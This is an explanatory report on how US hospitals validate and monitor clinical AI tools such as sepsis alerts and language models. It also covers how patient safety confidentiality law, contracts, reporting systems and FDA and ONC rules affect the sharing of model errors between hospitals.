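Withholding alerts for some patients is easiest to defend at the start, when nobody knows whether the alerts do more good than harm. At that stage it is an ordinary randomized trial, and patients without an alert may also avoid unnecessary treatment. Withholding is much harder to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help, but drift may not appear until years later. A hospital could limit the harm by hiding only alerts just above the threshold, where the risk is lowest, but it would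 then learn little about the sickest patients.

Hospitals can switch on the alerts one ward at a time, in random order, which raises fewer ethical concerns. The wards still waiting serve as the comparison group, and their patients get the same care as before. But once every ward has the alerts, no comparison group remains.

Other methods don't deprive anyone of an alert. The hospital can keep the data from the silent trial and retrain on them, though they become outdated. It can count a transfer or an early treatment as the event, but then unnecessary treatments count as successes. *AI as an intervention* recommends using causal methods to estimate from existing records how patients would fare under a different policy. Such an estimate could compare patients whose alerts clinicians followed with those whose alerts they ignored. The comparison works only if the records show why clinicians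 followed some alerts and ignored others, and clinicians may ignore an alert because the patient looks well without recording that reason.

### When to retrain or switch off

Measured accuracy can fall because a data connection has broken, the patients have changed, or clinicians are preventing the events the model predicts. Analysts should check for these causes in that order before deciding whether to retrain. Repairing an input or moving the threshold is quicker than retraining and easier to undo. A retrained model is in effect a new model, so the hospital can first run it alongside the old one without showing its output to clinicians.

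Switching a model off is also risky, because clinicians may have been looking for the problem less carefully since it was introduced. A hospital that turns off its sepsis alerts could temporarily return to a checklist. Hospitals would benefit from deciding in advance what result would lead to a pause and who can order one at night or on a weekend.

It isn't clear how often hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on models in use, found many recommendations about ownership, feedback and retirement but little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, change and retire models in routine practice.

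### How many hospitals test their models

The best-known figures come from Paige Nong and colleagues, who analyzed 2,425 US hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models.

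Chang and colleagues, who work for the federal government, compared the 2023 survey with the 2024 one. The share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Including hospitals that had tested only some or a few models raises the 2024 figures to 82% and 74%. Nong's figures appear to count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models, so comparing 61% with 82% would greatly exaggerate the progress.

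Testing varied widely with hospitals' resources. These are the shares that had tested or monitored all or most of their models in 2024.

| | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Uses the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another record vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

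Accuracy testing at independent hospitals did not increase (44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024). These hospitals were much less likely to use predictive models (37%, compared with 86% of hospitals in health systems), so fewer of their patients were exposed to untested models.

The true rate of useful testing is probably lower than these figures suggest. Hospitals reported on their own work, and only about half of those surveyed responded in 2024. The question covered data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could count a test that its parent organization ran in a large one. The results from Epic's first model in nine hospitals show why a test at another hospital may not be enough. Only about 3% of hospitals said they had tested none of their models for accuracy, but another 15% didn't know, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's software.

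### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The Joint Commission is the main organization that accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a membership group of health systems, companies and patient advocates. In September 2025 they published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. Its seven elements are governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training.

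Under the guidance, a hospital should ask before buying a tool how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will adjust or validate it on patients like the hospital's own. The hospital should also negotiate in the contract who will monitor the tool. After launch, it should run more frequent checks on tools that influence treatment than on those that help with paperwork. Vendors should tell the hospital about updates so it can do an extra check. The advice is sensible, but it sets no minimum accuracy, sample size or schedule, so two hospitals could both follow it and do very different amounts of testing.

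CHAI (2026) added more detail in May, when it released playbooks with basic controls for eight areas, including third-party vendors and the management of a model from purchase to retirement. In June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the playbooks. The certification covers organizations, not individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*).

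Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification. According to Healthcare Dive, the process took three weeks, though the system had already used its own governance framework for four years. Three weeks is enough time to review policies, committees and records of past tests, but not to check whether each model is accurate. The certificate is therefore evidence that a hospital has a process for finding bad models, but the hospital may still be using some.

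The Joint Commission did not require hospitals to follow the guidance for accreditation when *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) reviewed it. Hospitals need accreditation to bill insurers, so a requirement would put far more pressure on them than a voluntary certificate does.

### Central testing and local testing

Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many can't afford to run an independent test for bias. They compare models with physicians, whose basic competence a state agency checks once so that each hospital doesn't have to. No such agency exists for AI, so CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to do the checking. The Biden administration supported this approach, but the Trump administration opposes it because it fears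 that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench the biggest vendors and become an unofficial regulator.

Central testing also provides larger samples. A small hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and sepsis in 3% of them has 60 cases. If the model catches 36 of these, the measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could easily be between 48% and 72%. A year of data would not distinguish a mediocre model from a good one, and the hospital would have almost no chance of finding a bias against a small group of patients. A laboratory with data from 50 such hospitals would have 3,000 cases. It could also compare competing products on the same patients, which few hospitals can do.

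The argument for testing models locally is that their accuracy depends partly on where they are used. Wong and colleagues found that the performance of Epic's second sepsis model varied widely between four health systems, and they recommend that institutions validate it locally. A laboratory also can't choose the alert threshold without knowing how many alerts a hospital's nurses can answer. Even the comparison with physicians partly supports local testing, since hospitals keep reviewing the work of licensed physicians.

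The results from Summa Health suggest that a hospital can sometimes rely on another institution's evidence for how well a model ranks patients. A small hospital could manage the remaining work, such as checking the inputs and counting the alerts, though even this may be hard for some clinics. CHCANYS, which represents community health centers in New York, says the centers' problems include limited data systems, stretched compliance staff and little bargaining power with vendors. But an analyst running a silent trial could notice within a day that white blood cell counts never reach the model. This check doesn't require 3,000 cases of sepsis, and a central laboratory couldn't do it.

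## Confidentiality law and the reporting of errors

A hospital that finds a fault in a model can repair its own copy, but other hospitals may be using the same model. Whether they hear about the fault depends largely on three bodies of law, which cover error reports, patient privacy, and contracts and trade secrets.

An invented case shows how these laws work. Hospital A uses a vendor's sepsis model. In March the vendor sends an update that stops the model from receiving lactate results, so it scores every patient as if nobody had ordered the test. In May a woman with sepsis gets a score just below the alert threshold. She receives antibiotics six hours late and dies. Hospital A's safety team reviews the case, then finds and repairs the broken connection. Hospital B installed the same update and has the same fault. An analyst there could fix it in an afternoon, but only after someone tells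 the hospital about it.

### What federal law protects

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005 to make hospitals more willing to examine their mistakes. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services, the Act lets them report and study errors without fear of increased liability. A hospital that chooses to take part works with a patient safety organization, a federally listed public or private body that collects and analyzes error reports from many providers. The law calls the protected reports and analyses "patient safety work product".

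The definition in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* gives a hospital two routes to protection. The reporting route covers material that the hospital prepares for a patient safety organization and sends to it. The deliberation and analysis route covers discussions within the hospital's "patient safety evaluation system", its process for collecting and analyzing information for the organization. The hospital doesn't have to send these discussions to anyone.

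Protected work product is privileged, so a patient who sues generally can't obtain it or use it as evidence. This matters most to the woman's family. Work product is also confidential, so the hospital may not disclose it except in listed situations, a restriction that matters most to hospital B. The U.S. Code sets a penalty of up to $10,000 for each knowing or reckless disclosure of work product that identifies a provider, a patient or the person who made the report.

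Courts can still obtain medical records, bills and other original records, as well as anything the hospital keeps separately from its evaluation system, even if a copy has gone to a patient safety organization. The family can therefore obtain the woman's chart, which shows when she received antibiotics, but probably not the safety team's discussion of why nobody checked the lactate results after the update.

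### Court decisions for and against protection

Hospitals often record falls, drug errors, staff injuries and complaints in one electronic system, and they use the reports for several purposes. Courts disagree about whether such reports qualify for confidentiality protection.

The Eleventh Circuit sided with the hospital in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024). Tara Loux, a surgeon whom BayCare had fired after surgical errors, sued for discrimination and asked for internal files on doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to hand over the files because the hospital also used them for purposes other than reporting to a patient safety organization. The appeals court found no "sole purpose" requirement in the statute. It was enough that the files were deliberations or analysis within the evaluation system and that BayCare did not keep them separately from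 that system. BayCare had stored them in a secure database and written new documents elsewhere whenever Florida required a report. The trial judge then reconsidered and found the files privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

A Pennsylvania appeals court reached a similar result in *Boyle v. Main Line Health*. It protected two documents under the deliberation route, although the hospital had sent only one of them to its patient safety organization. Wilson Elser's *Pennsylvania Appellate Court Latest to Acknowledge PSQIA Privilege* (2025) attributes the result partly to the hospital's evidence that it belonged to such an organization, had a formal evaluation system and had produced the documents within that system.

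The North Carolina Court of Appeals reached the opposite result in *McGehee v. Farber* (2026). A man with a tear in his aorta died after UNC Medical Center discharged him, and his widow asked for an incident report about his care. The hospital had sent the report to a patient safety organization, but it also used such reports for routine quality improvement. The court held that the hospital had not shown it created the report for the organization. It found the BayCare decision unpersuasive because that case concerned the deliberation route.

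In the New York Appellate Division's *Adams v. Bassett Healthcare Network* (2026), a nursing assistant claimed that a hospital had fired him for reporting unsafe conditions. He sought two incident reports, including one he had written. The court ordered their disclosure because there was no evidence that either had reached a patient safety organization. Audibert (2026), in *The New York Appellate Division's First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection*, points out that the hospital had relied on the deliberation route to privilege, which does not require that a report reach such an organization.

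These decisions suggest that an analysis written inside a separate safety system is easier to protect than a first report of what happened. Hospital A might have to disclose a nurse's report that the antibiotics were late but not the safety team's later analysis. The result would also depend on the state and on how well the hospital had documented its process.

State law may offer a second protection, often called peer review privilege. In North Carolina it covers the proceedings of a medical review committee, the records it produces and the materials it considers, but not information available from other sources. In the New York and Pennsylvania cases, the hospitals also claimed protection under state law and lost because they had not properly shown that the required review took place. The New York court said the purpose of its state's law was candid review of physicians, so it's less certain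 how such laws apply to a committee that reviews software.

Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records about "any adverse medical incident". In 2017 the state's supreme court held that federal law did not protect these records from disclosure. Florida's First District Court of Appeal later weakened that right in *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles*. According to the law firm Post & Schell, the court ruled that federal law controls when a hospital can't comply with both federal and state law.

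### Alert logs, prompts and validation reports

The courts in these cases ruled on incident reports and quality files, not on records of a model's behavior. The statute still gives some basis for predicting how courts would treat such records.

| Record | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score or alert saved in the patient's chart | Open | It is part of the medical record |
| Automatic log of scores and alerts | Open | The software creates it in ordinary use |
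| Saved prompt and answer from a language model | Open | The same |
| Validation study before purchase | Probably open | The hospital needs it to decide whether to buy |
| Monthly accuracy report | Uncertain | The hospital may use it for both operations and safety analysis |
| Safety team's analysis of a missed case | Probably protected | It is deliberation, if the team works within the evaluation system |

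"Open" here means that a court can order disclosure. Other hospitals and the public have no general right to see a hospital's alert log.

The disagreement between courts could affect whether the monthly accuracy report is privileged. Under the BayCare reasoning, a hospital could use the report to adjust a threshold and still keep it privileged as safety analysis, but under the North Carolina reasoning, routine operational use would weaken the hospital's claim to privilege if it relied on the reporting route. A hospital that wants to protect its analysis may therefore be tempted to put all its monitoring into the evaluation system.

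Storing records in a patient safety evaluation system would not protect those that other laws require. HHS warned about storing required records this way in its guidance *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016). According to HealthExec, the department found that some providers had kept required records in their evaluation systems and then claimed the records had to stay confidential. If a state required hospitals to keep validation results, a hospital that stored them in its evaluation system would also need a copy outside it, and that copy would not be confidential.

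### Whether hospital A may tell the vendor and hospital B

Hospital A's analysis could help the vendor correct the update for everyone. But if the analysis is patient safety work product, the hospital needs an exception to share it with the vendor. The exceptions are listed in the regulations under the Act, the eCFR's *Patient Safety Organizations and Patient Safety Work Product* (2008).

| Who receives the analysis | Main condition | Whether it can reach hospital B |
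|---|---|---|
| The vendor, as hospital A's contractor | The contract covers patient safety work for hospital A | No, the vendor may return it only to hospital A |
| The vendor, as a company with reporting duties to FDA | FDA regulates the model | No, the vendor may pass it on only to FDA, hospital A or others with similar duties |
| Hospital B | Hospital A removes names and other direct identifiers | Yes |
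| Hospital A's patient safety organization | The organization removes the same identifiers before passing it on | Yes, if hospital B also reports to that organization |
| Anyone | Hospital A makes the analysis nonidentifiable | Yes, but it loses its protection |

The first two routes let the vendor learn from the error but restrict what it can do with the analysis. The vendor could still correct the software and send every customer a new version. Repeating hospital A's analysis in a warning would be riskier, but hospital B needs a warning because its patients may have low scores until the new version arrives.

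Hospital A can make an analysis nonidentifiable by hiring an expert to certify that the risk of identification is very small, or by removing a long list of details, including the date of the event except for the year. A report dated only "2026" can't show that the fault began after the March update, though it can still include the software's version number.

The simplest solution is to share the facts without the safety team's analysis. The U.S. Code lets anyone separately analyze an issue that the team has already studied. An analyst at hospital A could see in the ordinary logs that lactate results stopped arriving after the update and report this to the vendor as a software defect. The vendor could then tell every customer.

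The family's lawyer could ask for the defect report, which might help the family argue that hospital A should have noticed the missing results in March. But the logs would show the same gap, so withholding the report would give hospital A little protection and leave hospital B's patients at risk.

Vendors can also claim protection for their own analyses. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a developer of health information technology counts as a provider when it reports on the safety of such technology, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. A vendor could therefore send a candid study of a faulty update to a patient safety organization. Protection might encourage engineers to admit mistakes, but it could also keep the study from customers. HHS has closed one loophole by requiring any patient safety organization related to an FDA-regulated company to agree to give FDA any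 work product that the company has to report.

### Patient records and privacy

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how hospitals share identifiable health information, but it allows some sharing for safety work. A hospital can give records to a vendor that helps it check the quality of its care, as long as a written contract limits what the vendor does with them. HIPAA calls such a vendor a business associate. The hospital can generally share only the information the vendor needs for the task.

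Patient safety organizations are also business associates, and the U.S. Code treats their work for a hospital as part of the hospital's own operations. Hospital A can therefore send the woman's records to its patient safety organization without her family's permission.

A vendor that works for more than one hospital can combine their records to compare the model's accuracy, if its contracts allow this and the comparison serves the hospitals' own operations. This is useful because the vendor may be the only party with data from hundreds of sites. But the vendor would usually need patients' authorization, or de-identified records, to develop a new product for sale.

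HIPAA doesn't prevent hospital A from telling hospital B that the March update stopped lactate results from reaching the model, because that message contains no patient information. Hospital A usually can't send the woman's identifiable chart unless hospital B also treated her, but hospital B doesn't need the chart.

Language models raise a harder privacy problem. A sepsis model's inputs sit in fixed fields, so an analyst can delete the ones that identify a patient. A prompt to a language model may contain a clinician's notes, in which the patient's name, job or family history can appear anywhere. To find out why the model gave bad advice, the vendor may need the prompt's exact wording. Removing identifying details could also remove the words that caused the error, such as an abbreviation that the model misread.

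### Gag clauses

Contracts can stop a hospital from sharing a warning even when the patient safety and privacy laws allow it. In 2009, *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause*, by Ross Koppel and David Kreda, described contracts for record software that shifted liability to hospitals. It also described what critics call gag clauses, which restricted what users could tell others about faults. Under such a clause, a hospital could repair its own software but might breach the contract by sending another hospital a screenshot of the problem.

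The 21st Century Cures Act limits confidentiality clauses for vendors that want federal certification for their record software. These vendors may not restrict communication about matters such as usability, security, users' experiences and how people have used the software. ONC's 2020 regulation implementing the Act gave the strongest protection to reports of hazards and adverse events made to government agencies, accreditors and patient safety organizations. It let vendors keep some restrictions on other communications, including on information about parts of the software that users don't see.

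This last exception matters more for learned models than for most rules. A nurse can tell colleagues that the sepsis alert often comes late, since this is a user's experience. A vendor might object if an analyst published the model's weights or the steps that turn a patient's record into a score. It is less clear whether the exception covers a report that the lactate input is missing, because users see the effect on the scores but may never see the input itself.

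The limits on gag clauses will remain even if ONC carries out its proposal to drop the model card requirements. Congress wrote those limits into the statute, so ONC can change the details of its regulation but can't abolish the basic prohibition.

The larger gap concerns vendors that don't need certification. According to McKnight's, the Cures Act requirements cover companies that develop or offer certified health technology. A company that sells only a sepsis model or a chatbot for physicians may have no certified product, and its contract could forbid hospitals from publishing test results. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate that clause away, but a small clinic is more likely to accept the standard contract.

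### Trade secrets and access to logs

Vendors often treat a model's design, weights and training data as trade secrets. This makes it harder to find the cause of an error, but a hospital can measure how often errors occur without access to this information. The Michigan researchers did this for Epic's first sepsis model, but they needed a record of its scores.

Access to logs may therefore matter more to a hospital than access to the model. For each score, a useful log would contain the time, the inputs as the model received them, the software version, the threshold and whether an alert appeared. With this log, hospital A can see that every lactate field has been blank since the March update. It can also find other patients for whom an alert may have failed to appear. If the log contains only final scores, the hospital has to look for a change in thousands of patients' scores, which also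 vary for ordinary reasons.

For a language model, the log also needs to include the full prompt, any articles the software retrieved and the answer the clinician saw. The answer needs to be saved because running the prompt again may not reproduce it.

Where the software runs often determines who has these records. If it runs inside the hospital's record system, the hospital can arrange to keep them. If it runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital may have to ask the vendor for evidence about the vendor's own mistake, and the vendor may already have deleted it. When a physician uses a phone app under a personal account, the hospital may have no contract with the vendor.

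A hospital can address many of these problems in the contract before it buys a product. The contract could require the vendor to deliver complete logs and keep its own copy for several years. It could also let the hospital report faults to other customers and publish its accuracy results. These terms wouldn't force the vendor to reveal the model's weights, so the vendor could still keep most of what it wants secret.

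### What reporting systems catch

Even with no legal obstacles, someone has to recognize the error and report it. Pennsylvania has the largest state database of such reports in the United States. Its hospitals and other facilities submitted more than 300,000 in 2024. They must report even events that cause no harm, which make up about 96% of reports, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*.

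Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, searched this database for events involving AI and found very few reports that described AI as a cause or contributing factor. The Patient Safety Authority's newsletter *October 2025* (2025), which carries the full article, describes a misread image and a new monitoring program that produced so many notifications that staff were slow to notice an urgent one. More often, AI had helped to find or prevent a problem, for example by detecting something on a scan that a radiologist had missed.

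The low number is weak evidence that AI rarely causes harm. Taylor warns that searches miss an event if the report doesn't mention AI or the product's name. Staff may not know that the software uses AI, or that its design contributed to the event. A clinician may also follow a wrong recommendation without anyone recognizing the error until much later.

In the invented case, no alert appeared, so nothing on the screen connects the late antibiotics with the sepsis model. The nurse who reports the delay would probably file it under delayed treatment, and a search for "artificial intelligence" would not find it.

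It is also unclear what staff should report. Rebecca Jones, who directs data science at the Patient Safety Authority, asks whether it counts as an event when a clinician rightly disregards a tool's recommendation. Reporting every false sepsis alert would overwhelm the reporting system, but if staff report none, the database can't show that a model has become less accurate.

Individual reports work better for faults that affect everyone in the same way. The newsletter describes a nurse whose pager stopped receiving heart monitor alarms one Sunday evening. She sent test messages to the other pagers on her unit, and none arrived. Her report revealed that alarms had failed throughout the hospital, although no other unit had noticed. Engineers restored them by 12:30 a.m. A single test message could prove this fault, but a single missed case of sepsis can't prove that a risk score is faulty.

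The Patient Safety Authority asks staff to write "AI" and the name of the product in their reports. Medicare's incentive program for clinicians offers credit in 2026 for adding a field for "AI-attributable events" to a reporting system, according to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*. The definition covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions, including simple rules, so hospitals would also need to record which kind of tool was involved. Staff also can't use the field to report a model's failure to raise an alert if they don't know it happened.

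In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated With FDA Medical Device Reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports to FDA about devices that use AI or machine learning. They judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to AI, but 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. These figures can't show how often such devices fail, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported. Much decision support falls outside FDA's regulation of devices, so its errors may never enter FDA's database.

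### How few reports reach the national database

The 2005 Act was supposed to let hospitals across the country learn from each other's errors. Patient safety organizations can send reports to a national database, which publishes statistics without identifying anyone. The HHS inspector general concludes in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) that the program has fallen short of this goal.

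Many errors never enter the reporting system. An earlier review by the inspector general found that hospitals failed to capture 49% of harm events among Medicare patients. Most of the hospitals in that review worked with a patient safety organization, but they couldn't pass on events they hadn't recorded.

Few of the recorded events reach the national database. In 2023, 44 patient safety organizations told the government that they worked with hospitals, but 23 of them used a version of the standard format that the database requires. Three of the 44 had sent it any data in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one organization told the inspector general that it alone collects 500,000 a year.

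Organizations have little reason to pay for the extra work because the published statistics mostly show broad trends, such as the types of events reported. Some hospitals also fear that other federal agencies will see their reports and punish them, although the database's contractor removes identifying information before any agency gets access. Even if hospital A's report reached the database, hospital B might learn that delayed treatment is common but not that the March update had broken the sepsis model.

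### Whether confidentiality is worth its cost

Supporters of confidentiality argue that staff will say less about their mistakes if lawyers can read what they write. The American Medical Association warns in *Confidential patient safety information threatened in Florida court case* that disclosure in lawsuits could stifle the sharing of information. The argument is plausible, because an analyst at hospital A who skipped a check after the March update is more likely to admit it if the admission can't appear in court. The hospital needs to know about the skipped check to prevent another.

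There is less evidence that this candor has made patients safer. The inspector general reported in 2019 that more than half of acute care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization and that nearly all of those hospitals found the relationship valuable. Some studies show improvements at individual hospitals, but there is little research on the program's effect nationwide. The share of hospitalized Medicare patients who experienced harm was 27% in 2008 and 25% in 2018. The rate might have risen without the program, so these figures don't prove that it failed.

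Some hospitals avoid patient safety organizations because they don't trust courts to uphold the privilege, and those that do take part may report less for the same reason. A patient advocacy organization told the inspector general that hospitals may be using the privilege to escape responsibility for substandard care, but the inspector general did not establish whether this was true.

The case for confidentiality is strongest for what people say about their own and their colleagues' mistakes, and much weaker for technical facts, such as the software version in which an input stopped working. Another hospital can act on such a fact without knowing who failed to notice the problem. Sharing these facts but keeping the discussions confidential would preserve most of the benefit of candor and reduce the risk to other hospitals' patients.

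Hospitals need to share numbers to detect a decline in accuracy that has no obvious technical cause. A hospital with 19 sepsis cases a month would take ten months to collect the roughly 190 needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, while ten such hospitals could collect them in one month. The inspector general suggests a federated data model, in which each organization runs the same query on its own records and shares only the results. This method could also work here. Each hospital could count the sepsis cases its model caught before and after an update, without sending anyone a patient's chart or a safety team's discussion. The hospitals would first have to agree on a definition of sepsis, and each would have to keep its threshold the same during the comparison.

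## What regulators require of vendors and hospitals

No US regulator checks every decision support tool before hospitals use it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews only software that counts as a medical device, and Congress has excluded much decision support from that definition. ONC, which certifies health record software, has required vendors to give users basic facts about their predictive tools, but the requirement ends on December 28, 2026. Federal law prohibits hospitals from discriminating through the tools they use, and a few states have added rules for clinicians. The European Union has stricter rules but has postponed the main ones for AI.

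### The four criteria for avoiding FDA review

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption for decision support. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern of repeated measurements such as a heart tracing.
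2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The exemption depends on the software's purpose, not on whether people wrote its logic or an algorithm learned it. In March 2026, FDA presented examples that suggest how the criteria apply to three tools.

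| Criterion | Amiodarone reminder | Sepsis alert | Language model's treatment advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met if it uses only occasional measurements | Met if it uses only text |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met | Met if the information comes from accepted sources |
| 3. Recommendations | Probably met | Not met, because it gives a specific diagnostic result | Met if it lists options |
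| 4. Independent review | Met | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Depends on the urgency and on what the clinician can check |
| Result | Probably exempt | Device | Depends on the patient and the answer |

FDA guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device. The agency's reasons would also apply to an alert based on the SIRS checklist, even though a nurse can check that alert in seconds. But calling a product a device doesn't mean FDA has reviewed it. The guidance describes how the agency reads the law and isn't binding, so FDA would have to pursue a vendor that reads the law differently.

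Language models are harder to classify because one product can answer many kinds of questions. A physician could ask the same chatbot about one patient with chronic low back pain and another with back pain after an accident. According to the FDA, software that recommends a care pathway for the first patient can avoid review, while software that does so for the second is a device because that patient may need immediate treatment.

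The second criterion could also be a problem for language models. FDA says software fails it if nobody can verify that its information comes from well-understood and accepted sources. A tool that searches guidelines and cites them has a stronger case than one that answers from what its model learned in training.

Supporters of the exemption can point to the number of rules in a typical hospital and how often those rules need repair. Brigham and Women's Hospital fixed its amiodarone reminder the day after finding the fault. If every reminder were a regulated device, staff might have had to work out whether the repair needed FDA approval, and patients would have gone without the reminder for longer.

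### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022 and replaced it in January 2026.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Device | FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Device | The same leniency can apply |
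| Urgent decisions | Fail the third criterion | Count against the software under the fourth |
| Transparency | Plain-language account of the algorithm, data and validation | Much the same, with the most useful information first |
| Automation bias | A reason to treat specific or urgent advice as a device under the third criterion | A reason to doubt independent review under the fourth |

The biggest change concerns single recommendations. A tool that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history still fails the third criterion, but FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. The same applies to a score that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA still intends to regulate such a score if it predicts events in the next 24 hours.

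The new leniency applies only to failures of the third criterion. If urgency had counted only under that criterion, a sepsis alert might have qualified, but urgency now counts under the fourth.

The change makes sense for many simple tools. The 2022 guidance gave vendors a reason to add poor alternatives to a good recommendation so that the software would show a list. Physicians would then have had more to read, with no gain in safety.

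But the leniency depends on whether only one option is appropriate, and with a language model this can change with every patient. The author of a rule can settle the question once, before anyone uses the rule, while a language model has to settle it in each answer and may get it wrong. For example, FDA's leniency covers software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. For a woman with abdominal pain, a model might output only a stomach infection because it missed that ectopic pregnancy was also likely. This patient may also need urgent care, so the tool could fail the fourth criterion, but a similar error could occur in a patient with a disease that progresses more slowly.

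### Whether clinicians can really review the basis for advice

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that vendors state the software's purpose, intended users and required inputs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated it, including the data they used and the results. The software should show relevant facts about the patient and identify what is unknown.

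A physician can learn from the description of the validation how often the software is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient. A physician who reads that 13% of a sepsis model's alerts are correct, for example, still has to examine the patient to find out whether a given alert is correct. Showing what information the software lacks is more useful in an individual case. If hospital A's sepsis model had displayed "no lactate result received", a physician who had just seen a lactate result in the chart could have spotted the broken connection.

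The criterion covers what the vendor intends clinicians to be able to do, not how well they do it. A tool with citations could satisfy the FDA and still mislead its users, because physicians tend to accept a wrong answer when a citation seems to support it.

The FDA accounts for automation bias by treating tools for urgent decisions more strictly, reasoning that people in a hurry have too little time to consider other information. This is plausible, but the trial in Pakistan showed that having enough time doesn't guarantee careful review.

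Suppose two vendors describe their data and validation equally well, but physicians catch 60% of one tool's severe errors and only 15% of the other's. Both tools could meet the fourth criterion. FDA could tell the tools apart by asking for a study in which physicians review advice with planted errors. Such studies would be too expensive to run for every reminder in a hospital, but they would be reasonable for a tool that recommends treatments to thousands of physicians.

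In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including language models (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The paper proposes classifying risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but insists that the framework should not cover software outside the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). If FDA rates a tool as lower risk because a physician approves its advice, the rating will be accurate only if physicians catch enough of the tool's errors.

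### The AI model card

The government can also influence decision support through ONC's certification program. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified health record software to take part in some Medicare programs. National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

Since 2012, ONC had required certified software to be able to cite the source of a rule. The HTI-1 regulation added a requirement for predictive tools, which took effect on January 1, 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023). Record vendors had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied. ONC calls these source attributes, and together they make up the "AI model card".

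According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a card had to cover who developed and funded the tool, whom it was meant for, its known risks, the data behind it, how well it performed, and how the vendor would maintain it. Vendors also had to identify and reduce the risks of their predictive tools and keep this work up to date.

The requirement applied only to tools that a vendor supplied as part of its certified record software. ONC counted another company's model if the vendor explicitly offered it to customers, but not a model that a hospital bought and connected on its own, or a chatbot on a physician's phone.

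The other limit was that vendors had to disclose test results but didn't have to do every test. ONC let them state that no information was available for some source attributes, including validation on outside data, results from a hospital's own patients and studies of the tool's effect on outcomes. This kind of information eventually revealed the problems with Epic's first sepsis model. Still, a hospital that saw this statement would have known that it had to test the model itself.

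### Why ONC is removing the model card

ONC proposed a deregulatory rule called HTI-5 in December 2025 and finalized it on October 26, 2026. The proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). One of the revisions eliminates the source attribute and risk management requirements for predictive tools. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Until then, vendors still have to provide the source attributes.

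The government estimates that the HTI-5 rule will save $1.55 billion, equivalent to about $108 million a year indefinitely (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). That estimate covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost.

In its proposal, ONC gave four main reasons for the change. California Attorney General Rob Bonta answers each of them in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026).

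| ONC's reason | California's answer |
|---|---|
| Clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards | Hospitals say they need this information from vendors, and ONC could improve the cards |
| The expected benefits have not appeared | Lack of evidence so far doesn't justify giving up on transparency |
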